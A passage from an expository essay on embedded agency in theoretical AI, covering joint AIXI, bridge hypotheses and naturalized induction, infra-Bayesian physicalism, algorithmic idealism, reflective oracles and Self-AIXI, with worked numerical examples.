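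Here *π*_t is the content of the agent's tape at step *t*, and *ρ* is the designer's best estimate of how the world works. The utility function *u* scores the history so far, and *γ*_t is the weight given to step *t*. The formula no longer contains actions or percepts. The best agent is the highest-value starting content *π*₁ that fits within a fixed number of bits.

Orseau and Ring give an example on the Game of Life board. If the limit is 10,000 bits, the designer can fill a 100-by-100 square of cells, and the cells around it may be in any state. The utility is 1 while a certain pattern, the agent's "heart", survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the board, may reach the heart and destroy it. The best starting square is the one whose heart lasts longest on average. After the first step, nothing keeps the agent inside its original square or marks the agent's boundary.

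The anvil is no longer a special case, because a starting square that lets something crush its heart gets a low score. Orseau and Ring's model also avoids the problem of self-reference, because the designer compares all the possible starting squares and the agent doesn't have to represent itself. The best square may or may not contain a model of itself. The model also lets us ask which worlds would most probably have produced a given set of bits that implements an intelligent agent. We can't ask that in AIXI's framework, because it takes the agent's existence for granted.

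But the comparison of starting squares happens outside the world. Orseau and Ring say that only the programmers who write *π*₁ make any real choice, and the programmers belong to the world too. They also admit that we know very little about the right *ρ* for our universe.

Wyeth and Hutter say that the model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness but assumes so little that they aren't convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence. The heart example partly supports this doubt. Life has small patterns called eaters that can absorb a glider and then recover. If a ring of eaters happened to protect the heart best, the formula would pick the ring, even though the ring learns nothing and predicts nothing. Orseau and Ring expect that a large enough agent may need to learn about its surroundings to survive. That may be true, but it depends on the surroundings, and the formula doesn't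 describe how the learning would work.

### Predicting actions along with percepts

Wyeth and Hutter made a much smaller change to AIXI. Their agent, **joint AIXI**, treats its whole history (action, percept, action, percept) as a single string and applies Solomonoff's *M* to it. Each hypothesis is now one program that produces the agent's actions as well as the percepts. The probability of the next percept is

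*M*(history, *a*_t, *e*_t) / *M*(history, *a*_t)

and joint AIXI chooses the actions with the highest expected reward according to these predictions.

This makes an action count as evidence. For example, joint AIXI might start with two equally likely hypotheses. In one, the room is warm and the agent presses left 90% of the time. In the other, the room is cold and the agent presses left 10% of the time. When joint AIXI considers pressing left, its probability that the room is warm rises to 90%, although the button doesn't affect the heating. Ordinary AIXI would stay at 50%, because its hypotheses don't predict which button it will press. Wyeth and Hutter describe joint AIXI's behaviour as a form of evidential decision theory, in which an agent judges an action partly by what it indicates about the world.

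Researchers had generally assumed that this kind of agent would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter found no detailed analysis. They tested it on about the simplest possible world, in which each action is 0 or 1 and the percept is a reward equal to the action, so a typical history is 00 11 11 00 11. Lattimore and colleagues had already studied strings like this, in which every second bit copies the one before. They remarked that any child would quickly learn the pattern, but showed that for some choices of the free bits, *M*'s probability for the copied bit does not converge to 1.

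The proof builds the free bits to exploit the weight that *M* gives to strings ending. An adversary could pick a number *n*, start with an empty string and watch the estimates of *M* rise from below. Whenever the estimate for the string plus one more bit goes above 2^−*n*, the adversary adds the opposite bit. Each time, the string loses at least 2^−*n* of its weight, so this must stop after a finite number of bits. At that point neither continuation has a weight above 2^−*n*, but the string itself has a much larger weight, since a short program that knows *n* can run the same procedure. For *n* = 30, the two continuations together have at most 2^−29, while the string has roughly 2^−10, ignoring constant factors. The short program prints the string and then runs forever without adding another bit, so *M* assigns nearly all of the string's weight to it ending there.

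The adversary then adds a new string, built with an *n* large enough to outweigh everything so far. Finally, writing each bit twice gives a history of the copying world in which *M* repeatedly assigns substantial probability to no percept following the latest action. No computer could produce the whole sequence, because no program can determine when one string ends and the next should begin.

Using this result, Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the whole record of copied percepts falls towards zero. This can't happen to ordinary AIXI, because the copying world is one of its hypotheses and has a fixed positive weight. The probability it gives to the record never drops below that weight, whatever the actions.

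*M*'s bounded loss doesn't also protect joint AIXI, because the bound covers only the total loss on the joint string of actions and percepts. "Each percept copies the action" isn't a complete hypothesis about that string, since it gives no probabilities for the actions. "The actions are coin tosses and the percepts copy them" is complete, and *M* predicts the whole string nearly as well as this hypothesis does. But *M* may predict the actions better than the coin-toss hypothesis and the percepts worse.

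The failure is milder than it sounds. Lattimore and colleagues note that the probability of the correct bit stays above some fixed positive number and eventually stays well above the probability of the wrong bit. So joint AIXI doesn't come to expect the wrong percept, though it always assigns some probability to there being no percept at all.

One repair is to divide *M*'s probabilities for the possible next symbols by their sum, so that they add up to one. In the example with 010101, the probabilities for 0 and 1 become 16/17 and 1/17. Wyeth and Hutter show that, with this normalisation, joint AIXI's probability for the correct next percept approaches 1 in every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whatever the actions are, provided that the percepts never stop.

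The proof, also by Lattimore and colleagues, relies on the fact that a computer can check a deterministic rule. If a program's output breaks the copying rule, a computer can find the first violation and cut the output off there. Programs that first break the rule at a given point therefore have little more weight than programs that print one exact string and stop. As the history gets longer, that weight becomes negligible compared with the weight of all the programs whose output begins with the true history. Lattimore and colleagues were surprised that normalisation mattered, because they knew of no other result in the field that depended on it. Whether the repair also works in environments that involve chance is an open problem, though Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

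An adversary who knows *M* chooses the harmful actions, whereas joint AIXI follows its own policy. Wyeth and Hutter assume the worst case only because that policy isn't one of joint AIXI's hypotheses, which makes it hard to prove anything useful about the actions it will take. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce a harmful sequence. There is some reason for optimism in the copying world, where pressing 1 always earns the most. Nobody has proved that joint AIXI settles on pressing 1, but if it does, its history becomes an endless row of 1s, which is computable, so Solomonoff's result guarantees that its predictions will converge.

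Meulemans and colleagues note that Wyeth and Hutter meant joint AIXI as an illustration of how embedding can fail, and did not offer it as a good design. They expect that joint AIXI, like AIXI, is too hard to compute to belong to its own hypothesis class. Its hypotheses now describe agents as well as surroundings, but probably none of them describes joint AIXI. (Wyeth and Hutter favour another variant, which uses reflective oracles to put the agent and its hypotheses on the same level.)

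## A machine that must find its own sensors in the world it models

Every hypothesis on AIXI's list is a program that prints percepts. Suppose one of these programs models a workshop with a camera in it. Most of the program describes the workshop, but some part has to pick out the signal in the camera's cable and print that rather than, say, the temperature of an anvil. The laws of physics don't supply this part, because they apply to the cable in the same way as to everything else in the room.

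An embedded agent receives a stream of data and builds a model of a world. To test the model against the data, it needs a **bridge hypothesis**, a rule that specifies which events in the modelled world are its own observations. *Naturalized induction* is the wider problem of how an agent should learn about a world that contains and runs it.

### Three colours on a nine-tile board

*Building Phenomenological Bridges* (Bensinger, 2013) introduces a machine called Cai, whose data consist of the colours cyan, magenta and yellow. So far it has received

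CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY

and it has to predict what comes next. Cai assumes that it lives on a three-by-three board of white, black and grey tiles, and that it is the black tile in the middle. Only the four tiles that share an edge with it can affect it directly. It therefore guesses that each group of four colours shows those neighbours, in the order south, west, north, east.

Bensinger compares two explanations of the data. In both, cyan normally stands for black, yellow for white and magenta for grey. The hard observation to explain is in the third group, where the north tile appears cyan after being yellow twice. Under hypothesis A, this results from the board's laws. Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, except that a white tile between a white one and a grey one turns black, and further rules determine when black tiles turn white again. Under hypothesis B, swapping is the only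 rule, and the tile appears cyan because Cai sees a grey tile to the north as black. Both hypotheses fit all sixteen colours, but they differ on what is on the board now and what Cai will see next.

Hypothesis A has more complicated laws than hypothesis B but a simpler bridge. A learner has to count the complexity of both the laws and the bridge. Bensinger points out that if the bridge's complexity didn't count, Cai could believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule linking each atom to some elaborate experience. If Cai instead insisted on the simplest possible bridge, it would conclude that the world consists of objects shaped just like its own sensations.

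The designers could write one bridge into the machine and prevent it from considering others. Bensinger advises against this, since the designers aren't certain how the machine's data arise from physics, and its hardware may change. Bridges also cover internal senses, not only eyes and ears. A machine that can sense how much memory it is using learns that the universe contains a copy of it with at least that much memory.

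### Does a world cost more bits than it saves?

To see why a machine should model a world rather than just look for patterns in its data, we can compare the two approaches using Solomonoff's weights, which give a program of length ℓ a weight of 2^−ℓ. The figures below are invented.

Take a machine with a colour sensor. A *stream program* describes only the readings. It spends 300 bits on patterns, such as darkness at night, and then an average of 0.1 bits per reading on corrections where the patterns fail. After *n* readings its length is 300 + 0.1*n*. A *world program* computes an entire world and reads the data off it:

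| Part of the world program | Length |
|---|---|
| Laws | 400 bits |
| Starting state | 800 bits |
| Address of the machine in that world | 300 bits |
| Bridge from the sensor to the data | 500 bits |
| Total | 2,000 bits |

If the world program gets every reading right, it needs no corrections, so it becomes the shorter of the two when 300 + 0.1*n* exceeds 2,000, which happens after 17,000 readings. The odds are 2^700 to 1 in favour of the stream program at 10,000 readings and 2^300 to 1 in favour of the world program at 20,000. Every ten readings double the odds in favour of the world program, so between readings 16,900 and 17,100 they go from about a thousand to one against it to about a thousand to one in favour.

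The world program doesn't always end up shorter than the stream program. If the sensor faces a blank wall, the patterns never fail, so the stream program needs no corrections and stays shorter forever. A real world also has a starting state far too complicated to describe in 800 bits, so a world program has to keep adding facts about the sensor's surroundings as they come into view. It can still end up shorter if each fact accounts for many readings. Suppose each object takes 100 bits to describe and accounts for 5,000 readings. The world program then grows by 0.02 bits per reading, against 0.1 for the stream program, and becomes the shorter of the two after 21,250 readings.

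Solomonoff's scheme lists both programs, so a learner that uses it can come to favour a program that models a world. Problems arise when something happens to the sensor.

### An engineer swaps two wires

Suppose an engineer says she will swap the sensor's red and green wires at noon. The stream program does not model the wires or the engineer. Unless similar events have affected earlier readings, it predicts the old patterns will continue.

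The world program can predict the swap, but its predictions for the data depend on the bridge. One possible bridge is "the data are the colours of the light that reaches the lens". Another is "the data are the signals that enter the computer". Both fit every reading before noon equally well, so those readings cannot favour either. If the bridge about signals is ten bits longer, the machine gives it odds of about 1 to 1,000 and confidently expects red things to go on looking red. It is wrong about its next observation even though it has the right laws and the right state of the world. The first red object it sees after noon refutes the bridge about light.

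A machine can't learn about its own destruction in the same way, since no reading arrives afterwards to correct it. *Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger, 2014) describes a dualist version of Cai that, like AIXI, predicts that its colours will keep coming after an anvil smashes its sensor. A naturalized Cai can predict that the sequence will end. Solomonoff's list includes programs that stop printing exactly when the modelled sensor breaks, but whether a learner favours them depends on which bridge is shorter.

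A model of only incoming and outgoing signals also can't represent changes to the mind itself, such as memory loss caused by a pill. Bensinger's naturalized Cai knows which of its tiles do the sensing, which move it and which hold its goals. If it wants as many grey tiles as possible, it can work out, without its designers listing the dangers, that damage to its sensor would lead to worse decisions and so to fewer grey tiles.

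V_V, a commenter on the post, doubted that the distinction was so fundamental. V_V argued that humans start out as intuitive dualists but still learn that drugs and head injuries affect thinking, so a clever enough machine would add a model of itself if this improved its predictions. That seems right for any machine whose hypothesis class includes such a model, but the argument doesn't apply to a machine whose hypotheses all describe only an exchange of signals.

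Thinking also has physical effects. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, imagines an agent in front of a box of ten prizes. It can safely take one, or do a very long calculation to crack the box and take all ten. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. The agent's reward depends on how hard it thought as well as on what it did, so two agents that make the same move can get different rewards.

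### Which worlds contain the learner?

In his report, Soares tries to state the problem of naturalized induction as exactly as Solomonoff stated his own problem. Solomonoff had to choose a set of possible environments, a way to score predictions and a weight for each environment. Soares finds that all three choices are still open for an embedded learner.

Almost no program contains the learner, so the environments should presumably be limited to worlds that do. But "contain" is hard to define. We could search a world program's memory for the learner's exact text, but this would miss a copy written in another programming language. If we search instead for anything that computes the same function, Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can always tell whether two programs compute the same function.

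Scoring an embedded learner's predictions is awkward because the learner can change what it has to predict. It might build better sensors, or it might shut itself in a dark cupboard and predict every reading perfectly. Soares wants to give simple realities more weight, but nobody has a list of possible realities to weigh. The Standard Model of particle physics seems computable to any finite precision, but physicists of earlier centuries were just as comfortable with Newtonian physics, which was later replaced.

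The list also has to include worlds that the learner can't compute. A learner that considers only fast programs, like the time-limited version of AIXI, is too slow to be on its own list, and so is any world that runs it. Soares observes that such a learner would give its own existence a probability of zero.

### Looking for the programs that the world is running

Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, propose to do without bridges. They think a bridge probably takes more bits to describe than the laws of physics do. They argue that extra bits can hurt practical learners far more than a learner like Solomonoff's, for which a thousand extra bits lead to only about a thousand bits' worth of bad predictions. For example, a six-digit password contains about 20 bits of information, but an agent that has to guess it needs half a million tries on average.

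They also object that bridges give the observer unearned importance. Suppose a robot has never seen all its camera's pixels go black, and someone is about to throw a towel over the camera. The hypothesis "the laws of physics change when every pixel is black" fits all of the robot's data, and the extra clause might add only ten bits, so the robot assigns a probability of roughly one in a thousand to the towel changing the laws of physics. A description of the same event in terms of particles would be enormously long. Bridges also leave the robot open to manipulation. A being in some hypothetical universe might simulate the robot's surroundings and put the readings where a very short bridge could specify them. If that made the robot's hypothesis 300 bits shorter, the robot would be almost certain that it was in the simulation.

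Their alternative starts from three objects. The first is a **computational universe**, which assigns an output to every program. With two programs *Q* and *R* that each print 0 or 1, there are four computational universes. Only one is correct, but an agent that hasn't run the programs doesn't know which.

The second is the set of possible states of the physical world. Different hypotheses may describe these states in different terms, such as atoms or quantum fields.

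A hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical world and the outputs of programs, including how physical events would depend on those outputs. "Infra-Bayesian" means that the belief is a set of probability distributions, and that the agent judges a plan by the worst of them. Kosoy and Appel had earlier proposed this approach for learners whose hypotheses don't include the true world.

The third object, the **bridge transform**, takes such a hypothesis and determines which programs the world is running. A world runs a program, in this sense, if something physical depends on the program's output. Suppose a program *Q* prints 1 if a certain huge number is prime and 0 otherwise, and there is a laptop with a lamp.

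- If the lamp would be green for 1 and red for 0, the lamp carries the answer, so the world is running *Q*.
- If the lamp would be green in either case, the lamp gives no reason to think that the world is running *Q*.
- If the lamp would be green with probability 80% for 1 and 20% for 0, the two cases overlap. It is as if the lamp showed the answer 60% of the time and a random colour the other 40%. The probability that the world isn't running *Q* is then at most 40%.

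In the general case, the transform gives the set of computational universes consistent with physics. If the lamp shows that *Q* prints 1, but nothing depends on *R*, the set contains two universes, one with *Q* = 1 and *R* = 0 and the other with *Q* = 1 and *R* = 1.

The test works only if the agent is unsure what a program prints. If the agent already knows that *Q* prints 1, it has no second case to compare, and *Q* counts as running everywhere. Kosoy and Appel therefore need the agent's beliefs to leave some mathematical facts entirely open.

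### How the agent finds itself

The agent has access to its own source code, which Kleene's recursion theorem makes possible. This program takes a history of actions and observations as input and prints the next action. The agent can therefore look for the histories on which the world is running this program. If a robot arm's movement depends on what the program prints for "red, green, green", the world is running the program on that history, and the agent has seen red, green and green. Nothing in the world depends on what the program would have printed for "red, red, red", so the agent hasn't seen that history.

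An observation just is an input on which the world runs the agent's program, so no separate address or bridge is necessary. If the engineer swaps the wires, the world will run the program on a history with green in place of red. If an anvil flattens the computer, nothing physical will depend on what the program prints for longer histories, and the agent's history ends. The towel also becomes less mysterious, because a hypothesis in which it breaks physics has to describe the towel physically, and all those bits count against the hypothesis.

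Kosoy and Appel offer this as a formal solution to naturalized induction, and they prove that the bridge transform behaves sensibly in finite worlds. For example, if two programs always print the same thing, the agent can drop one of them without affecting the result. Kosoy and Appel haven't proved that their agents learn faster than dualist ones, which was a large part of the motivation. A hypothesis has to get the links between programs and physical events right, and it isn't obvious how many observations that takes.

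The best-known difficulty is that such an agent can have only certain preferences. The bridge transform can establish that the world is running a program but never that it isn't, because a finer description of physics might still reveal some small event that depends on the program, however carefully the agent has looked. Kosoy and Appel therefore require its preferences to be *monotonic*, meaning that running more programs never makes a world worse by the agent's standards.

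For a selfish agent, this makes death the worst possible outcome. Extra copies of the agent can only improve an outcome, even if they lead miserable lives, because in Kosoy and Appel's construction an outcome is as good as it is for the copy that does best. Human preferences don't seem to work like this, since we can imagine worlds that we think would be better off empty. Kosoy and Appel think the most plausible explanation is that humans aren't perfect physicalists, but they also consider that the formalism may be wrong or that we should accept its odd consequences. In a review of the post a year later, Kosoy called this apparent conflict the strongest objection and conceded that every known solution required accepting some strange philosophical conclusion. A later post, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, calls the monotonicity requirement the biggest limitation of the original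 theory and gives new definitions that remove it.

### Starting from the observer

The physicist Markus Müller goes in the opposite direction. *Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2025) begins with a patient who is dying in 2048 and has paid a company to scan their brain and run it in a simulated world. The patient asks the doctor, "Will I really wake up in the computer simulation?" The doctor laughs and says this isn't a real question, because the patient already knows that there is a human being now and that there will be a computer running a simulation later.

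Müller thinks the patient's question is a good one. No outsider could answer it by experiment, because the simulated person will say "yes, I woke up" whether or not the patient did. His general point, which he calls Restriction A, is that physics doesn't always determine what agents should believe. A full description of the world can leave open what a particular observer should expect to experience next.

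His theory, **algorithmic idealism**, treats that expectation as fundamental. It describes an observer by the information that makes up its present state, and gives probabilities for its next state. The state can be represented as a string of bits *x* that contains everything the observer remembers and perceives, and that grows one bit at a time. The chance that the next bit is *b* is then Solomonoff's *M*(*xb*) / *M*(*x*), perhaps with some adjustment. Solomonoffintended this as a method for predicting what an unknown source would do, but Müller in effect treats it as a law of nature. An updated version of his paper (2026) sums up the theory as the assumption that universal induction would work in all regimes, including those where nobody else can check the result.

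Under *M*, a 2,000-bit program is 2^100 times as likely as a given 2,100-bit one. An observer that remembers 20,000 colour readings should therefore expect the next one to come from the shortest programs that fit its memory. In the earlier example, the shortest was the program with laws, a state, an address and a bridge. So the observer's experiences will continue as if it lived in a world with simple laws, although such a world is not among the theory's assumptions. Müller describes this external world as an approximate phenomenon that emerges from the observers' states.

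The theory also applies to Boltzmann brains, which are brains that form by chance out of random matter, complete with false memories. Müller claims that we should never bet on being one that is about to dissolve into chaos, even in cosmological models where they vastly outnumber ordinary brains and each of us would therefore seem likely to be one. The comparison in bits shows roughly why. A program that produces 20,000 orderly readings and then noise has to specify when the noise begins, which for most moments takes about 14 extra bits. The observer should therefore give that particular ending a chance of about one in 16,000, which doesn't depend on how many such brains the universe contains.

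Müller assumes that a finite amount of classical information can describe everything that matters about a person, and he acknowledges that this is controversial. His two postulates also allow several formal versions, which matters more for the patient than for ordinary physics. Over a long run of data, the choice of universal computer hardly affects predictions. But the patient faces a single unprecedented event, where a difference of ten bits would turn even odds into a thousand to one.

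Müller raises the objection that predictions are worth little if nobody can check them. He replies that the same theory makes both public and private predictions, so its success with the public ones is evidence for the private ones. This would be more persuasive if algorithmic idealism had predicted some public result that ordinary physics didn't, but in standard situations it is supposed to agree with physics. The doctor also agrees with physics, yet draws no conclusions about waking up. The case for the private predictions therefore depends mostly on whether Müller is right that he has found the simplest way to extend scientific induction.

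### The same machine on both accounts

Kosoy and Appel start with physics and derive from it which histories an agent is living through. If there are two copies of the agent, and the world therefore runs its program on two histories, the agent learns about both but gets no probabilities for which one it will experience. Kosoy and Appel suggest that humans might need an extra "theory of epiphenomena" to predict which one they will experience. Müller starts with those probabilities and has to derive everything else, including the fact that different observers mostly agree about their surroundings.

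The two accounts can agree about the swapped wires. If the machine has good enough evidence about its sensor, it should expect green where it would have seen red. They disagree about what happens to the machine if an anvil destroys the computer, although onlookers would see the same wreckage under either account. According to Kosoy and Appel, the machine's history ends there, unless some other part of the universe runs the same program on a longer history. Müller holds that shutting down a simulation doesn't in general end the lives of its inhabitants, because the odds for an observer's next state depend on its present state and not on what happens to particular hardware.

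## Agents that predict their own actions

No world on AIXI's list contains AIXI, because AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any of those worlds. Adding AIXI to the list doesn't solve the problem, because its choices depend on the list. The longer list defines a slightly different agent, which isn't on it either. Meulemans and colleagues describe the same loop for two players trying to learn each other's strategies. If the first player adds the second's best strategy to her list, her beliefs change, which may change her own best strategy. The second player must then add her new strategy to his list, which may change his best strategy, and so on. The players need a list that already contains the best strategies for anyone whose beliefs range over that list.

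Small lists like this exist. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose they play it repeatedly, and the list contains every strategy of the form "cooperate until round *t* or until the other player defects, then defect forever". A player who believes that her opponent uses one of these will want to defect shortly before he does, and that strategy is also on the list. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best strategy is no longer on the list. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced the grain-of-truth condition in 1993, and nobody found a large list that meets it for another 22 years.

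### An oracle that may toss a coin

Two programs can't predict each other by simulation, because each would have to simulate the other simulating it, and neither would finish. Theorists sometimes get around such limits by imagining an oracle, a device that solves problems no program can solve. A halting oracle, which can determine whether any ordinary program will stop, isn't enough here, because it lets a program predict ordinary programs but not other programs that consult the oracle.

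Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, defined an oracle that answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle. The programs may toss coins, so the questions are about probabilities: "Does program *M* output 1 with probability greater than *p*?" For a program that always finishes and outputs 0 or 1, a **reflective oracle** follows three rules:

- If the probability is greater than *p*, it answers yes.
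- If the probability is less than *p*, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly *p*, it may answer at random, with any odds.

A contrary program *C* obtains its own text, asks the oracle whether *C* outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability *q*, then *C* outputs 1 with probability 1 − *q*.

- If 1 − *q* is greater than 1/2, the oracle must always answer yes. Then *q* = 1 and 1 − *q* = 0, which is a contradiction.
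- If 1 − *q* is less than 1/2, the oracle must always answer no. Then *q* = 0 and 1 − *q* = 1, which is also a contradiction.
- If 1 − *q* is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer at random, and *q* = 1/2 is consistent.

So the oracle has to toss a fair coin, and *C* outputs each digit half the time. Other programs can learn these odds from the oracle, which must answer yes when asked whether *C* outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.49, and no when asked about 0.51. But no question reveals which digit *C* will output on a particular run, because the oracle tosses a new coin for every call. The diagonal argument still rules out a correct prediction that *C* can read before it acts, but the oracle gives correct odds that *C* can't make wrong.

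Some programs never output anything. The oracle treats their missing probability as if it were divided between 0 and 1 in some way, so its answer about a program that loops forever may be yes, no or a coin toss. A yes therefore doesn't show that the program halts, and Leike and colleagues prove that reflective oracles can't serve as halting oracles. Dividing the missing probability also removes the gap in joint AIXI, which always kept some probability for the history ending.

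### Why consistent answers exist

Finding a consistent answer for *C* alone is easy. But the oracle's answers must be consistent for infinitely many programs at once, and these programs can query it about one another in long chains and loops.

The restaurant owner who published a forecast could always find one that would come true, as long as her customers' response had no jumps. The scientist who told Ann which drink she would order could not find a true prediction, because Ann had only two options. An oracle that had to give a definite yes or no would have the same problem, since the right answer jumps from no to yes as a program's probability passes *p*. The third rule fills in the jump by allowing any mixture of yes and no when the probability is exactly *p*.

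To prove that a reflective oracle exists, Fallenstein and colleagues start with an arbitrary table that gives each question a probability of yes. The table determines how every program behaves, and this behaviour determines which tables are acceptable. A reflective oracle is a table that is one of the acceptable tables it determines. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists if, roughly, there is always an acceptable table, any mixture of two acceptable tables is acceptable, and the limit of acceptable tables is acceptable. With infinitely many questions, the proof needs an infinite-dimensional version of the theorem.

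The proof doesn't show how to find the table. But Fallenstein and colleagues turn some finite sets of questions into a game in which each Nash equilibrium gives a consistent set of answers. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies where no player would gain by changing only her own. We can then find consistent answers with any method for finding equilibria.

### A list that contains its own best agents

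An agent can choose between two actions with a single question. Suppose action 0 leads to $20, which the agent values at 1, and action 1 leads to $15, which it values at 0.75. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(value of action 1 − value of action 0 + 1) / 2 = (0.75 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 0.375

and asks whether this is greater than 1/2. The oracle answers no, so the agent takes action 0. If the two actions were equally good, the oracle could answer at random, and either action would do. AIXI had no such help with near-ties, and this was one reason its choices were so hard to compute.

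The same theory applies when the world contains a second agent of the same kind. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match while the second wins if they differ. If the first player were more likely to show heads, the second would always show tails, and the first would then do better with tails. The oracle's answers are consistent only if both players show heads half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium. The randomness comes from the oracle, so the theory doesn't need to treat players as a separate category from other objects in the world.

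These agents already know what world they are in. Leike and colleagues extended the construction to agents that have to learn. The learner's list of hypotheses contains every program that can toss coins and consult the oracle. To update its beliefs about these programs by Bayes' rule, the learner has to divide by the probability that its mixture of hypotheses gave to the history so far. It can get this number by asking the oracle about its own text. The question concerns a shorter history than the one the learner is working on, so the calculation is not circular. A program with the oracle can therefore compute both the learner's predictions and its best actions, so the learner is on its own list. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, concludes that the true world can be on the learner's list even if that world contains other Bayesian learners of equal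 power.

Earlier theorems seemed to rule this out. The economist John Nachbar had shown that, in many repeated games, no class of strategies can have four attractive properties at once. One of them is roughly that for every strategy involving chance, the class also contains a deterministic strategy whose moves the first always has a reasonable chance of making. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) explains why the reflective class lacks this property. Consider a strategy that, at move *t*, queries the oracle about program number *t* on the list and does the opposite of its answer. This strategy differs from every deterministic program on at least one move. But it is also a program on the list, say number 5,000. At move 5,000 it queries the oracle about itself, and the oracle has to answer at random,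 so the strategy involves chance.

Kalai and Lehrer proved that Bayesian players in a repeated game end up playing close to a Nash equilibrium if each gives some probability to what the others actually do. The 2016 paper claimed that this result applied immediately to its agents. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of that paper's three authors, say the paper neither stated nor proved the claim quite correctly, and they supply a proof. They also drop its requirement that every player know the others are Bayesian.

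The players have to know which game they are playing. Otherwise they can play badly forever, even if the truth is among the hypotheses they consider. Leike and colleagues give an example with matching pennies. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads, so the first wins two rounds in three. The first would win every round by always showing heads, and the second would win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads. But each has a dogmatic prior that makes any departure from its routine look disastrous, so neither tries one. If the players use Thompson sampling instead, they come close to an equilibrium.

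Leike and colleagues also showed that a program can approximate one particular reflective oracle in the limit. The program takes the first *k* questions on a list and gives each a probability of yes, rounded to a multiple of 1/2^*k*. It checks these answers by running the *k* programs they concern for *k* steps, then moves on to *k* + 1, and backtracks whenever it finds no consistent way to continue. Each stage has only finitely many options, so every answer eventually settles, but nobody can tell when it has. The method is impractical because even the first ten questions allow about 10^30 ways to assign the probabilities.

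### An agent that is unsure what it will do

Reflective AIXI can model other agents like itself, but it still works out its own future actions by planning. In 2023, Catt and colleagues proposed **Self-AIXI**, an agent that predicts its future actions instead. It has beliefs about which policy it is running, as well as about the world. According to *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), each candidate policy gains or loses probability depending on how well it predicted the agent's actions. For example, if the candidates are "always press left" and "toss a coin", each left press doubles the odds in favour of the first.

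At each step, Self-AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that it will afterwards behave as its self-model predicts. It needs to find the best action only for the present step, while AIXI has to find the best action at every future step. Self-AIXI chose all its past actions this way, so its self-model can learn to predict that it will keep doing so, and the agent can then take its own good future choices into account. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that people may plan in a similar way, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will follow.

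AIXI's ten-move game with two levers (0.6 every time on the left, or a one-in-four chance of 1 every time on the right) shows what can go wrong. AIXI tried the right lever first because it took for granted that it would switch back if it got nothing. Suppose Self-AIXI thinks it would switch back only with probability *s*, and would otherwise go on pulling the right lever to the end. Trying the right lever is then worth

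1/4 × 10 + 3/4 × *s* × 9 × 0.6 = 2.5 + 4.05*s*

against 6 for staying on the left. The right lever is worth trying only if *s* is above about 86%. An agent that puts *s* at 80% will stay on the left and never find out that it was wrong about itself. (It would have switched, because after a failed pull the left lever pays 0.6 at once and the right lever pays nothing.) Its prediction that it will keep pulling the left lever is correct, but only because it has a false belief about what it would do otherwise.

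Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's, but Wyeth and colleagues found gaps in the argument. Catt and colleagues assumed that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers, but they gave no class of policies for which this is true. One such class is the set of all policies that a program with access to a reflective oracle can compute, which includes the policy of a version of Self-AIXI that uses the oracle to break ties. The argument also required the agent to be "reasonable off-policy", a technical condition that Wyeth and colleagues call slightly unnatural. They say nobody has shown that any combination of policies and worlds satisfies it.

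*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes a different remedy, in which Self-AIXI occasionally takes a random action. If the lever game restarts every ten moves, the agent will sometimes pull the right lever by accident and see what it does next. The paper gives a proof that the agent eventually comes within a small margin of the best possible performance, without the earlier assumptions. The agent has to keep making random moves, and some will be bad.

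### Predicting oneself and the world together

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, so it cannot learn about one from the other. Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agent's hypotheses are **universes**, each of which gives probabilities for both the agent's actions and its percepts. Joint AIXI also predicts both, but Meulemans and colleagues wanted a hypothesis class that also contains the agent.

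If *w*(*λ*) is the current probability of universe *λ*, then after the agent takes action *a* this becomes

*w*(*λ*) × *λ*(*a*) / *ρ*(*a*)

where *λ*(*a*) is the probability that *λ* gave to the action, and *ρ*(*a*) is the average of these probabilities over all universes, weighted by *w*. This is Bayes' rule with the agent's own action as evidence. The agent's beliefs about itself and about the world become coupled, because a universe that predicts its actions well gains probability along with everything else it implies about the surroundings.

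This is most useful when the surroundings contain similar agents, such as AI systems built from the same base model, animals that share genes, or strangers who have arrived at the same solution to a problem. An agent can then predict their behaviour partly by watching its own. Solomonoff's weights make such similarities more probable before any evidence comes in, because a program that describes two copies of something is hardly longer than one that describes a single copy. Suppose the agent's own program takes 1,000 bits, and "the other player runs the same program" takes 10 more. The agent then gives about one chance in 1,000 to facing a copy, and about one in 2^1000 to any other particular program of that length. If the other player's moves are too irregular for a simple rule to predict, each matching yes-or-no move roughly doubles the odds of a copy, so the odds are about even after ten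 matches.

The coupling can affect what the agent does as well as what it predicts. Suppose a single round of the prisoner's dilemma pays each player 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. The agent thinks that with probability *c* the other player is a copy that will make the same move, and that otherwise the other player chooses by tossing a coin. Under both hypotheses, the agent itself is equally likely to cooperate or defect.

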